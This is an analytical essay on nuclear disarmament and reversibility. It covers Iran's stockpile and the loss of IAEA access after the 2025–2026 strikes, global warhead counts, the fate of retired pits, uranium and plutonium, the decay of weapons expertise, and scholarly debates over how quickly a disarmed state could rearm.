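Iran had much more to lose than Iraq. By June 2025 it had a working enrichment industry and about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usual for weapons. The IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, but Iran says it has never sought a bomb. It also had many trained people. The nuclear centre at Isfahan employs thousands of scientists, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, and Carrigan reports that Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites by 2003.

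On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The two countries destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, including those at Natanz and Fordow, and hit the plant at Isfahan that converts uranium for enrichment. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel started a second war and hit nuclear sites again. The heavy fighting wound down in April, but as of mid-November 2026 there was no agreement to end the war, and talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had not begun.

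Before the first war, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. Since then Iran has let them into some undamaged facilities, most recently the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but into none of the bombed ones. On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material to other uses. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency cannot verify the location or condition of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, or the whereabouts of about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels.

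In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "widespread impression" that Iran's uranium stockpile was still where it had been before the first war, near a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, but they have never seen it. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. Satellite pictures taken before the second war showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), but such pictures cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

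The US State Department has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that the department is not completely confident that nothing is left of it.

Bombing in Iraq was followed by the most intrusive inspections the IAEA had yet carried out, but in Iran it ended most of the inspections already under way. The obvious reason is that Iraq's army had been beaten and its government had signed a ceasefire on the victors' terms. Iran has signed nothing similar, and it argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack the sites concerned. It also accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' work as legal cover, since both wars followed critical findings by the agency. The agency says Iran's treaty obligations still apply, and in September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council.

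### Whether force can destroy know-how

Israel has attacked people as well as buildings. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four people linked to the Iranian programme, and in November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western agencies considered the leader of Iran's pre-2003 weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for these deaths. In June 2025 Israel openly killed nuclear scientists. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that at least 14 had died and that losing the whole group had set Iran back by years. David Lammy, then the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over several decades.

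Both men had a policy to defend, since Zarka's government had ordered the killings and Lammy's wanted negotiations. Their claims are also compatible, because knowledge can survive in a country even when the few people who could use it quickly are dead.

How long the killings delayed Iran depends on how many other people had the same skills. The fourteen people killed were very few compared with the staff at Isfahan alone. But most nuclear scientists do not know how to design a weapon, and any Iranian who learned to do so before 2003 belonged to a small and ageing group. Someone who was 35 when that work stopped would have been 57 in 2025. Killing even a few such people could do serious damage unless they had taught others in the intervening twenty years, and outsiders do not know whether they had.

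The earlier killings did not stop enrichment. In April 2021, five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. By then hundreds of people must have known how to run its centrifuges, so the death of any one of them made little difference. Iran's progress in enrichment is almost no guide to how the killings affected weapon design, which Fakhrizadeh was believed to have led.

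The Livermore experiment of the 1960s suggests a rough limit to what killing designers can achieve. Three able newcomers produced a basic design in about three years with nobody to teach them. If Iran could find people as good and gave them the freedom to work, the death of every experienced designer might delay the design of a simple weapon by a few years. Manufacturing it would take more time, and a weapon small enough for a missile would take longer still. Knowing that their predecessors had been murdered might also put off some recruits and make others more determined.

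Official estimates of the delay do not isolate the effect of the killings. The best-known ones date from the weeks after the first war, so they also leave out whatever the second one destroyed:

- The US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, in an early assessment that leaked within days. Its analysts had little to go on so soon after the strikes, but they were contradicting their own president, which speaks for their independence.
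- John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman gave a figure of one to two years for the programme as a whole. Both spoke for an administration that had already declared success.
- Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said that the strikes had set Iran back by many years. Israel had started the war and wanted to show that it had been worthwhile.
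- Grossi said that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. He was trying to get his inspectors back in, and a continuing danger was the best argument for that.

These figures differ partly because they refer to different things. Iran might start a few centrifuges within months but need years to replace a large plant, and making a bomb from uranium it already has might take a different amount of time. No one can check these estimates while the bombed sites remain closed.

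The longer record suggests that bombing may not weaken a state's motive to build nuclear weapons. Israel had also bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq never managed to replace it. The Special Advisor to the DCI concluded that this loss pushed Iraq into a more secret enrichment programme by the mid-1980s. The raid closed off one route to a bomb and left Iraq with a slower, more difficult one. But ten years later several thousand people were working on the programme, and the coalition's planners failed to find its main centrifuge centre. Iraq might have started enriching uranium anyway, especially during a long war with Iran, so the raid cannot fully explain the programme.

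How much the scientists' deaths set Iran back depends partly on whether it can recover the missing uranium. If the bombing buried the stockpile beyond recovery, Iran would have to rebuild its enrichment industry and could train new designers in the meantime, so the deaths might not add to the delay. If Iran can still get at the uranium, most of the enrichment is already done, and a shortage of people who can turn the metal into a weapon could be one of its main obstacles.

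## What arsenal cuts since 1986 removed and what they kept

Outsiders bombed or dismantled much of the Iraqi and Iranian programmes, but the largest cuts in nuclear weapons were voluntary. The United States and Russia made nearly all of them while remaining the two largest nuclear powers. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps up to date, estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a drop of 83 percent. Most of that drop came in the 1990s.

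Whether a fall that large is a good start on uninventing the bomb depends on what happened to the material inside the warheads and to the people and plants that made them.

### How analysts count warheads

Most nuclear states publish almost nothing about the size of their arsenals. The United States has been the most open, though it has stopped and restarted disclosure several times. Its last published figure was 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and the FAS team subtracts later retirements to estimate about 3,700. For other states, analysts base their estimates on the number of missiles and aircraft the state has and the amount of fissile material it has probably produced. These can give different totals. Israel has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but the team estimates its arsenal at about 90, partly because it has too few missiles and aircraft to carry more.

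The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the same world total as FAS, but Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both estimates, so the match is not independent confirmation. Testimony to Congress provides a better check. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said Russia's stockpile was about 4,600 warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) gives about 4,400, so its figure for Russia is probably close.

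Analysts sort warheads by how close they are to use. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. Others are in storage, but the armed forces still have custody of them and plan to use them if necessary. These two groups make up the military stockpile. Retired warheads have left military service but are still largely intact while they wait for someone to take them apart. SIPRI (2026) gives these estimates for January 2026:

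| | United States | Russia | All nine nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | 4,012 |
| Stored | 1,930 | 2,604 | 5,733 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 9,745 |
| Retired | 1,342 | 1,020 | 2,442 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

These categories are easy to mix up. For example, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) excludes retired warheads from the country figures but includes them in the world total, so the country figures do not add up to the total.

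The difference matters because the total is still falling while the military stockpile is growing. In 2025 the total fell by 54 warheads and the stockpile rose by 131. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of usable warheads rose for the ninth consecutive year.

Changes this small partly reflect revised estimates. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 extra warheads, and Kristensen and Korda attribute that increase partly to new information about forces Russia already had. They also added 80 retired French warheads to the 2026 total, although France is thought to have taken the last of them off its submarines in 2023. Without that addition, the world total would have fallen by 134. Revisions of this size barely affect the 83 percent fall since 1986.

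### What happens to a retired warhead

In the United States, a retired warhead waits in storage until technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas take it apart. The pits stay at Pantex, and the secondaries go to Y-12, the plant that makes Fogbank. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the two plants hold roughly 20,000 pits and perhaps as many as 4,000 secondaries from dismantled warheads. The United States therefore has more than five spare pits for every warhead in its military stockpile.

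South Africa melted down and recast the uranium from its bombs, but the United States has kept thousands of its pits whole. The government is spending heavily on making new pits, so it evidently does not think the old ones meet all its needs. But if it wanted to enlarge its arsenal quickly, it could presumably reuse some of the old pits much sooner than it could make thousands more.

Many warheads are still waiting to be dismantled. The American queue shrank by 135 in 2025, and at that rate it would take ten years to clear. FAS estimates that Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 warheads a year, so its queue could last five to twenty years. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads will soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than the two countries dismantle old ones, and the world total would then start to rise.

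### Russian uranium in American reactors

A state can make highly enriched uranium useless for weapons by blending it with uranium that contains much less of the fissile form. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it to the United States as fuel for nuclear power stations, with deliveries ending in 2013. Russia cannot get that uranium back, because American reactors have used it. This is probably the most irreversible step either country has taken since 1986.

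Russia still has about 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of it in weapons or available for them, according to an estimate by four researchers from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter. Their margin of error is 120 tonnes, which is more than the combined stocks of every country except Russia and the United States. If Russia ever disarmed completely, inspectors would at first be unable to tell whether it had kept enough material for a major arsenal.

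Russia could also eventually replace the uranium it sold by enriching more. By the IPFM researchers' figures, its four enrichment plants have nearly seven times the capacity of those in the United States. Russia uses them mainly for reactor fuel, though, and the Soviet Union stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1988.

The United States has about 476 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and has set aside 115 tonnes of it for purposes other than weapons. Most of the 115 tonnes is for naval reactors, which run on highly enriched fuel, and only about 16 tonnes is due to be diluted.

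### The plutonium that stayed

Plutonium is harder to get rid of because there is no natural plutonium to dilute it with. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended making surplus weapons plutonium as hard to reuse as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel. The government could use it as reactor fuel or mix it with highly radioactive waste.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each. Russia dismissed mixing plutonium with waste as "just another form of storage", so the agreement required both countries to put most of the material through reactors. In 2002 the US Department of Energy expected this to cost $6 billion (in 2022 prices, as is the later figure) and to finish by about 2020. By 2015 the estimate had risen to at least $37 billion, with completion in 2059.

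The department then chose a cheaper method, which was to dilute the plutonium with non-radioactive material and bury it deep underground in New Mexico. President Putin objected that the United States could dig it up again, and suspended Russia's part in the agreement in October 2016. He had other grievances against the United States at the time, but the objection was reasonable. By one rough estimate, recovering buried plutonium would cost a few thousand dollars a kilogram, compared with more than $100,000 to extract new plutonium from spent fuel. Burial therefore wouldn't make rearmament very expensive, though other states would probably notice the mining.

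In October 2025 Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation altogether. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) explains that the agreement was never legally in force, because Russia ratified it in 2011 but never officially published the ratification law. A 2016 decree forbids Russia to use this plutonium in weapons. The panel thinks the decree still applies, though the appendix to the SIPRI chapter treats the status of 25 tonnes of the plutonium as uncertain.

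The American side of the programme changed direction again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to dilution and burial except where the Department of Energy has legal obligations to South Carolina, according to the department (2026). It now hopes private companies will turn some of the plutonium into reactor fuel. It is offering 19.7 tonnes and began negotiations in May 2026, according to IPFM's *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026).

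If this works, the plutonium will go through reactors, much as the 2000 agreement intended. But the United States has no reactors of the kind that can burn it, as Kovac (2026) points out in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*. Clarke (2026), in *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*, quotes a warning from Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, that the plan could encourage other states to develop technology that is also useful for weapons. The programme is meant to remove plutonium, but it would also teach more people how to work with it.

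At the end of 2024 the United States still had 49.4 tonnes of unirradiated surplus plutonium, more than the 38.4 tonnes it keeps for weapons.

### Why the United States destroyed its chemical weapons

The United States also had a large stock of unwanted chemical weapons after the Cold War, and it finished destroying the declared stock in July 2023.

That programme was also badly late and over budget. In the mid-1980s, officials and their advisers expected it to cost about $4 billion in today's money. The final cost was around $40 billion, close to the estimate that led the Energy Department to give up on using plutonium as reactor fuel. People in nearby towns objected to the incinerators, so the Army had to develop other methods for some sites. The technology for plutonium was at least as mature, since France has made plutonium fuel on an industrial scale since the 1970s. Neither cost nor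 technical difficulty explains why one programme finished and the other did not.

The organisations in charge are probably part of the reason. The Energy Department had little experience with plutonium fuel because the government had halted that work in 1977, so it relied heavily on a French company to design the plant. It had much more experience with burying waste, and had opened a burial site in New Mexico in 1999. A year after the agreement with Russia, Congress complained that the department was already considering alternatives and had asked for less money than expected.

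Until 1970 the Army's habit was to load chemical weapons onto ships and sink them in the Atlantic. But Congress didn't order it to destroy the whole stockpile until fifteen years later, and by then many of the people used to the old method had left. The new programme also brought in a lot of money, and Defense Department employees lobbied Congress for it.

The armed forces had also stopped wanting chemical weapons. In 1994 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate the Gulf War had shown that the United States did not always need such weapons to deter a chemical attack. No administration has said anything similar about nuclear weapons. With only two programmes to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of organisation from that of military demand, but demand seems at least as important. Demand does not explain everything, because the government had already declared that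 it did not need the 34 tonnes of plutonium for defence.

Destroying a stockpile also does much less to prevent rearmament with chemical weapons than with nuclear ones. Chemical weapons are cheap to make, and a country with a large chemical industry could replace them easily. Producing plutonium accounts for most of the labour and expense of making a nuclear weapon. The United States has destroyed its chemical weapons, which it could replace more easily, but kept its plutonium, whose loss would have slowed rearmament.

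### What happened to the know-how

South Africa dismantled six bombs and broke up the team that made them. The United States has dismantled thousands but has kept its laboratories and still trains designers, and Russia has kept its weapons complex too. A country needs many of the same specialists to maintain 3,700 warheads as to maintain 20,000, so the 83 percent fall in warheads is very weak evidence for uninvention.

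A country that gave up all its warheads might not lose much skill while doing so. *Nuclear Weapons Production Complexes in a Disarmed World* (2023) describes this as a paradox of disarmament. Closing the weapons plants would make rearmament harder, but the state needs some of them to store warheads safely, take them apart and deal with the waste. Pantex both assembles and dismantles American warheads. If its technicians took apart the last one, they would have recently practiced much of the work needed to put one together.

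The paper argues that governments should therefore decide what to do about each type of plant as well as the weapons. They have little experience to guide them. International inspectors do not visit the plants that make nuclear weapons, and countries' weapons complexes differ so much that a plan for the United States might not suit Russia. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to have a nuclear weapon programme but does not define the term.

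Still, the cuts did reduce the nuclear powers' capability. Dismantled warheads supplied so many parts and so much material that governments had less reason to make more. The United States stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1988 and highly enriched uranium in 1992. Britain, France and China had all stopped producing both by 1996, and Russia shut down its last plutonium production reactor in 2010. The store of old pits made it easier for the United States to go decades without replacing Rocky Flats. It also had fewer types of warhead to maintain, and so needed fewer specialised materials and suppliers. Los Alamos lost hundreds of staff in the mid-1990s.

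Uranium enrichment is a clear example of this decline. The United States built enormous enrichment plants during the Cold War, but almost all the capacity on its territory now belongs to Urenco, a European company. The only other American plant on the IPFM researchers' list is a pilot plant with less than a thousandth of the Urenco plant's capacity. In September 2025 the Energy Department ordered another pilot plant, partly to make highly enriched uranium for naval reactors. Its progress in recovering an ability it gave up in 1992 should give some idea of how much skill has been lost, although a slow start could also come from the usual problems with money and contractors.

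These losses support MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument better than the warhead count does, but it is hard to say how many of them the cuts caused. The end of testing, the FBI raid on Rocky Flats and competition from foreign enrichment companies all contributed. A country can also lose production skills without giving up its weapons. Y-12 lost the ability to make usable Fogbank while the warheads containing it were still in service.

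### Arsenals in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It limited the long-range weapons the two countries deployed, but it did not require them to destroy the warheads they removed or limit their laboratories and factories. Russia has said it will keep to the main limits for now. Outside estimates of the two countries' deployed forces will probably become less reliable, because the treaty provided much of the official data.

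China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. In 2022 the US Department of Defense predicted that it would have about 1,000 by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add roughly 80 to 95 a year, at least four times SIPRI's estimate of what it added in 2025. It does seem to be preparing for a larger force. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, though the institute's yearbook cites an American assessment of "more than 100". Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia now has in its military stockpile.

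Other states are moving in the same direction. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that France would no longer publish its size. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document.

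The new American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test flights have failed. These problems are with missiles, so they are weak evidence of whether either country can still make warheads. Both countries are also modernising their warheads and the plants that produce them, which gives a new generation of engineers and technicians some of the practice that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought they would need. All nine nuclear states are strengthening their arsenals, so the two-generation break that the sociologists had in mind has not begun in any of them.

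## How fast a disarmed state could rebuild

No large nuclear power has disarmed and then tried to rebuild, so researchers have had to rely on theory and partial cases. They disagree about how fast a disarmed state could rebuild, and about whether rebuilding quickly would make a disarmed world safer or more dangerous.

### Schell: deterrence without weapons

Jonathan Schell thought that surviving know-how, which Thatcher cited as an argument against disarmament, could help to keep a disarmed world stable. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed that the former nuclear powers should keep the ability to rebuild their arsenals. Any government tempted to break the agreement would know that it had little to gain, because its rivals could soon rearm too. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the London research centre VERTIC, explain that Schell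 would have let states keep fissile material, trained workers and production plants for this purpose.

The idea had a partial precedent in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology and materials. Ford (2024) points out in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* that under this plan, if one state seized what was on its territory, other states could do the same. The Obama administration also came close to Schell's position in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, holding that the United States would need a modern nuclear infrastructure and skilled weapons staff even after complete disarmament, as insurance against an aggressor.

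Another advantage of Schell's scheme, noted in a 1997 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, is that states legally allowed to keep the capacity to rebuild have less reason to hide a few finished bombs. This matters because inspectors would probably find a hidden bomb much harder to detect than a working factory. The defence analyst Barry Blechman argued that even if one state rearmed and the others followed, the world would be no worse off than it is now. That seems too optimistic, because a surprise attack might destroy the first few rebuilt bombs, while today's large arsenals are hard to destroy that way.

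### Schelling: the race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, made the best-known objection in a 2009 essay, *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* He expected disarmed states to keep plans for rapid rebuilding on high alert and to prepare to attack one another's nuclear plants. In a crisis, each government would fear that its rival had already started rebuilding. The first to finish a few weapons could use them to threaten the other side or to stop it from catching up. The essay develops Slocombe's argument in more detail, and the National Academy's report warned of the same rush to rearm.

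Suppose two rivals both need three months to rebuild. Even if the second notices nothing until the first has finished, it will be only three months behind. A monopoly that short might not be worth the risk of breaking the agreement, which supports Schell. But the first state could use those three months to bomb the second one's plants, so Schell's scheme works only if the plants can survive an attack. Cliff and colleagues cite James Acton and George Perkovich, two arms control specialists, on how hard it would be to ensure this. Inspectors have to know where the plants are and what they do, and an attacker could use the same information.

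If one state needed three months to rebuild and its rival needed twelve, the first would have a monopoly for at least nine months, and for a full year if it finished in secret. Christopher Ford argued in a 2010 paper that relearning after a long gap could be hard, and harder for some rivals than for others. One country might have a large civilian nuclear industry that kept many of the necessary skills in use, while its rival had closed nearly everything. Neither government could be sure which was ahead, because inspectors cannot measure skills the way they weigh uranium, so each might start early for fear of being slower.

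Ford said in 2024 that building nuclear weapons from scratch a second time would be "vastly easier". This need not contradict his earlier view, because rebuilding could be easier for everyone and still take one country years longer than another. In the same speech he complained that reviving American weapons production is difficult, slow and expensive, and that Russia and China know the United States would struggle to match them. If unequal production capacity already worries a country with 3,700 stockpiled warheads, it would worry a country with none much more.

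A defender of Schell could reply that a treaty might hold every state to the same level of readiness. That would reduce differences in plants and material more than differences in skill. It would also make cheating easier to hide, as the National Academy pointed out, because states could disguise illegal weapons work as legal work. States might also be unable to stay ready. Acton and Perkovich note that weapons laboratories already worry about recruiting and keeping good staff, even though they still have weapons to maintain.

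### VERTIC: five degrees of irreversibility

If readiness is dangerous, the alternative is to make rebuilding slow. The VERTIC study sorts the possible steps into five levels, each of which adds to the one before it.

| Level | What the state has done | What would still help it rearm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantled all warheads and stopped producing fissile material for weapons | Intact pits, other stocks of material, plants |
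| 2 | Destroyed the pits | Other stocks of material, plants |
| 3 | Destroyed its highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors | Civilian plants that could make more |
| 4 | Eliminated all plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium | Reactors and nuclear engineers |
| 5 | Eliminated every nuclear facility, including power stations | Records and former staff |

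If the United States dismantled every warhead now, it would reach only level 1, because it has thousands of plutonium pits in storage. South Africa is between levels 2 and 3, because it accepts inspections but still has uranium taken from its bombs.

To illustrate the levels, Cliff and colleagues invented a "Country A" with 129 warheads and two enrichment plants, one military and one civilian. At level 1, it closes the military plant or converts it to civilian work. But the civilian plant uses the same technology, so the country could turn it to weapons work fairly quickly. This is why Cliff and colleagues put so much weight on level 4. A state with no weapons-usable material and no means of making it cannot build a warhead, however good its other factories are.

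How fast a state could rebuild also depends on the order in which it disarms. In the study's example, a country dismantles its last warhead and then, after a change of leadership, decides a year later to rebuild. It would still have most of its material and plants if it had left them until last, but it could not rebuild quickly if it had been getting rid of them for years while it reduced its arsenal. Matthew Bunn of Harvard has suggested disabling warheads that are waiting for dismantlement by filling their hollow pits with wire, so that they cannot explode until someone has remade the pits. He thought a country could do this to thousands of warheads in a few weeks, whereas taking a single one apart may take weeks.

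One weakness of the scheme is that it ranks steps without estimating how many months each one adds. The paper acknowledges that the delay varies. For example, closing an enrichment plant makes little difference to a country that already has plenty of enriched uranium, and a country with intact pits does not need a factory to make new ones.

The levels also leave out skill, because a treaty has to depend on things inspectors can check. The study discusses MacKenzie and Spinardi's work and accepts that unused skills fade, but inspectors who can confirm that a plant has gone can't confirm that its former staff have forgotten how to run it. Some monitoring of those people would be possible, such as following what they publish, but closer monitoring would soon conflict with their right to privacy.

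Acton and Perkovich suggest that this problem would last about as long as the last generation of weapons workers. After that, they think, a former nuclear power would find it as hard to build the bomb as any other state would. It seems more likely that the former nuclear power would keep some advantage, because of its archives and its larger nuclear industry. Acton and Perkovich add that a government could shorten the wait if it stopped hiring weapons staff some years before it disarmed, except for the few needed to keep the remaining warheads safe.

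### Ritchie: what has to be kept going

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, gives skill a much larger place. He draws on research into how large technical systems, such as electricity grids, grow and decline. In his account a weapons complex is a network of four kinds of thing:

- materials, which include the buildings and tools as well as the uranium and plutonium;
- competencies, meaning what people know how to do;
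- meanings, such as the belief that the weapons keep the country safe;
- institutions, such as laboratories, military commands and budgets.

None of these lasts unless somebody recruits and trains staff, repairs the buildings and persuades politicians to pay. So while people tend to ask how anyone could ever get rid of the capability, Ritchie also asks how a state that had given up its weapons would keep it.

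He separates weak decline from strong decline. In weak decline, a state has stopped making the weapons but still has the other parts of the system and can reassemble them fairly easily. In strong decline, those parts have gone or no longer fit together, because the plants have closed, the skilled people have died, or the country has come to find the weapons unacceptable. A state can recover from strong decline, but it has to reinvent much of the system instead of restarting it. MacKenzie once compared this to a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, in which nobody alive had ever driven. People would in a sense have uninvented the car, even though libraries might still have books about engines.

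His main evidence is the United States in the 1990s, when all four parts weakened together, though no one had decided that they should. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and officers had less reason to make a career in them. The laboratories lost experienced people. Y-12 stopped making uranium parts in 1994 because of safety violations and took several years to restart. In 1998, officials estimated that moving the work of Rocky Flats elsewhere would take at least 12 years, and it has taken far longer. Critics in Washington called this "structural disarmament".

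The United States reversed the decline in its weapons expertise once it became worried. Congress ordered studies of the loss, and the government spent heavily on stockpile stewardship. The 1990s could therefore be read as evidence that a rich state can repair its weapons complex when it wants to. Ritchie argues that the repair took an enormous effort by a government determined to keep a large arsenal, and that a government that had chosen to disarm would have much less reason to make that effort. This is plausible for a state that disarmed willingly and felt safe, but less convincing for one that gave up its weapons reluctantly and still feared a neighbour.

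Nuclear testing offers closer evidence on whether a state can preserve an ability it isn't using. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Energy Department to remain able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises in Nevada and kept a list of retired experts they could call on. In 2001 the Bush administration set out to cut the time to 18 months. But in 2021 a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the country would struggle to meet even the existing deadline. The test teams had dispersed long ago and much of the equipment was no longer in use. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, had already written that the United States would have to reinvent the whole testing process.

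This is good evidence that a state's ability to test can decay even while it is ready on paper. It is weaker evidence about a state in a hurry, because these critics were thinking of a properly instrumented test, which combines as many as 15 specialties. In 2017 the Energy Department thought it could do a simple test in 6 to 10 months if it waived some of the usual procedures. A simple test might be enough for a government that only wanted to know whether its bomb worked.

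Ritchie also points out that ending a system takes work. When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid for secure storage and dismantlement, and helped set up centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian research to do. Such programmes make experts less likely to sell what they know abroad, but they can also keep a group of experts together, as Saddam Hussein tried to do in Iraq. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament* (2024), the record of a meeting of officials and researchers, suggests that some of these people could become inspectors in other countries. That seems sensible, but a disarmed world would then have to preserve some knowledge of weapons on purpose, because inspectors who did not know how to build a bomb might not recognise a programme that was building one.

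Meaning is the hardest part of the framework to test. Ritchie thinks disarmament would be most secure if people came to regard nuclear weapons as they now regard slavery or chemical warfare. Such a change would make rearming harder to propose. But the Syrian government used chemical weapons in the 2010s despite the taboo, so a stigma can fail when a government believes its survival is at stake.

Ritchie accepts that a determined state could probably rebuild if it was willing to spend the time and money. But he argues that a weapons complex would deteriorate further and faster than people expect once a country had really decided to give it up. That seems likely for modern warheads, though he agrees that a simple bomb would be easier to rebuild.

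### The odds of finishing unseen

To illustrate why the length of the delay matters, suppose three disarmed states secretly decide to rebuild. The first kept its fissile material and needs 3 months, the second kept only its plants and needs 12, and the third kept neither and needs 60. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering the work. All these figures are illustrative.

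The chance of going undetected for one month is then 0.9, and the chance of going undetected for *n* months is 0.9 to the power of *n*. The first state has a 73 percent chance of finishing before anyone notices, the second 28 percent and the third about 0.2 percent. Inspectors have the same chance of detecting each state in any given month, but the slower states have to avoid detection for many more months.

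The first row of the table below assumes that other governments always stop a programme as soon as they discover it. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Chance that the state gets its bomb | 3 months | 12 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of detection a month, and others stop it at once | 73% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 2% chance of detection a month | 94% | 78% | 30% |
| 10%, but others need six months to stop it | 100% | 53% | 0.3% |
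| 10%, but others act only half the time | 86% | 64% | 50% |
| 10%, but others never act | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Weaker detection helps the slowest state most in relative terms, raising its chances from almost nothing to nearly one in three. If other governments need six months to agree on sanctions or prepare an attack, detection is no use against the first state, which will have finished by then. Those six months hardly matter against the third state, because in half of all cases the governments would discover the work within seven months, more than four years before it was finished. If they never act, even a state that needs five years will get the bomb.

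Lost skill can therefore matter even if rebuilding remains possible. Suppose the old designers have died and relearning their work adds a year in every case. The first state's chance of finishing unseen falls from 73 to 21 percent, and the second's from 28 to 8 percent. The third had almost no chance to begin with, so an extra year makes little difference. It might even avoid the delay, because its new designers could learn while other people built the plants. On these assumptions, the loss of skill most restrains a state that has kept its fissile material, although such a state also needs the least skill to build a crude bomb.

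The example probably favours the inspectors too much by assuming that they get a fresh chance to find the programme every month. A well-hidden site may stay hidden, as Iraq's centrifuge centre at Rashdiya did throughout the 1991 bombing. If there is a 20 percent chance that a programme is hidden too well ever to be found, then even the 60-month state has a 20 percent chance of success, and extra years help the inspectors much less. The monthly chance of detection would also differ between the three states. Building a large new enrichment plant would leave many more traces than a small team working on metal that the country already had. But if that metal was under international inspection, the inspectors might soon notice that it was missing.

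Under a deal in the late 2000s, North Korea disabled parts of its Yongbyon nuclear site. Cliff and colleagues report that the measures were meant to keep it from restarting the facilities for about a year. Other governments failed to use this delay well. They knew when North Korea went back to work but could not agree on anything that would stop it. The VERTIC study argues that inspection deters a state only if there are penalties for cheating. Penalties can also backfire, as when the bombing of Iran ended most of the inspections there.

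### Ford: whether irreversibility is the right goal

Ford made the most direct case against irreversibility in December 2024, at a workshop of people working on it. He called the word dishonest. He argued that a state that has built nuclear weapons once can build them again, so disarmament can never be irreversible and it makes no sense to demand that it be.

Ford's complaint about the word "irreversibility" is fair, but it doesn't do much to weaken the research. The VERTIC study and Ritchie both treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, and Ritchie describes full irreversibility as an unreachable standard that is still useful as a guide. Ford himself says that the time and cost of rearmament are interesting questions.

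Ford's more serious objection is that a state may have good reason to rearm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not rule out that using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's survival was at stake. Ford argues that it would be mad for a disarmed country to have given up the option if it faced conquest and had no other defence.

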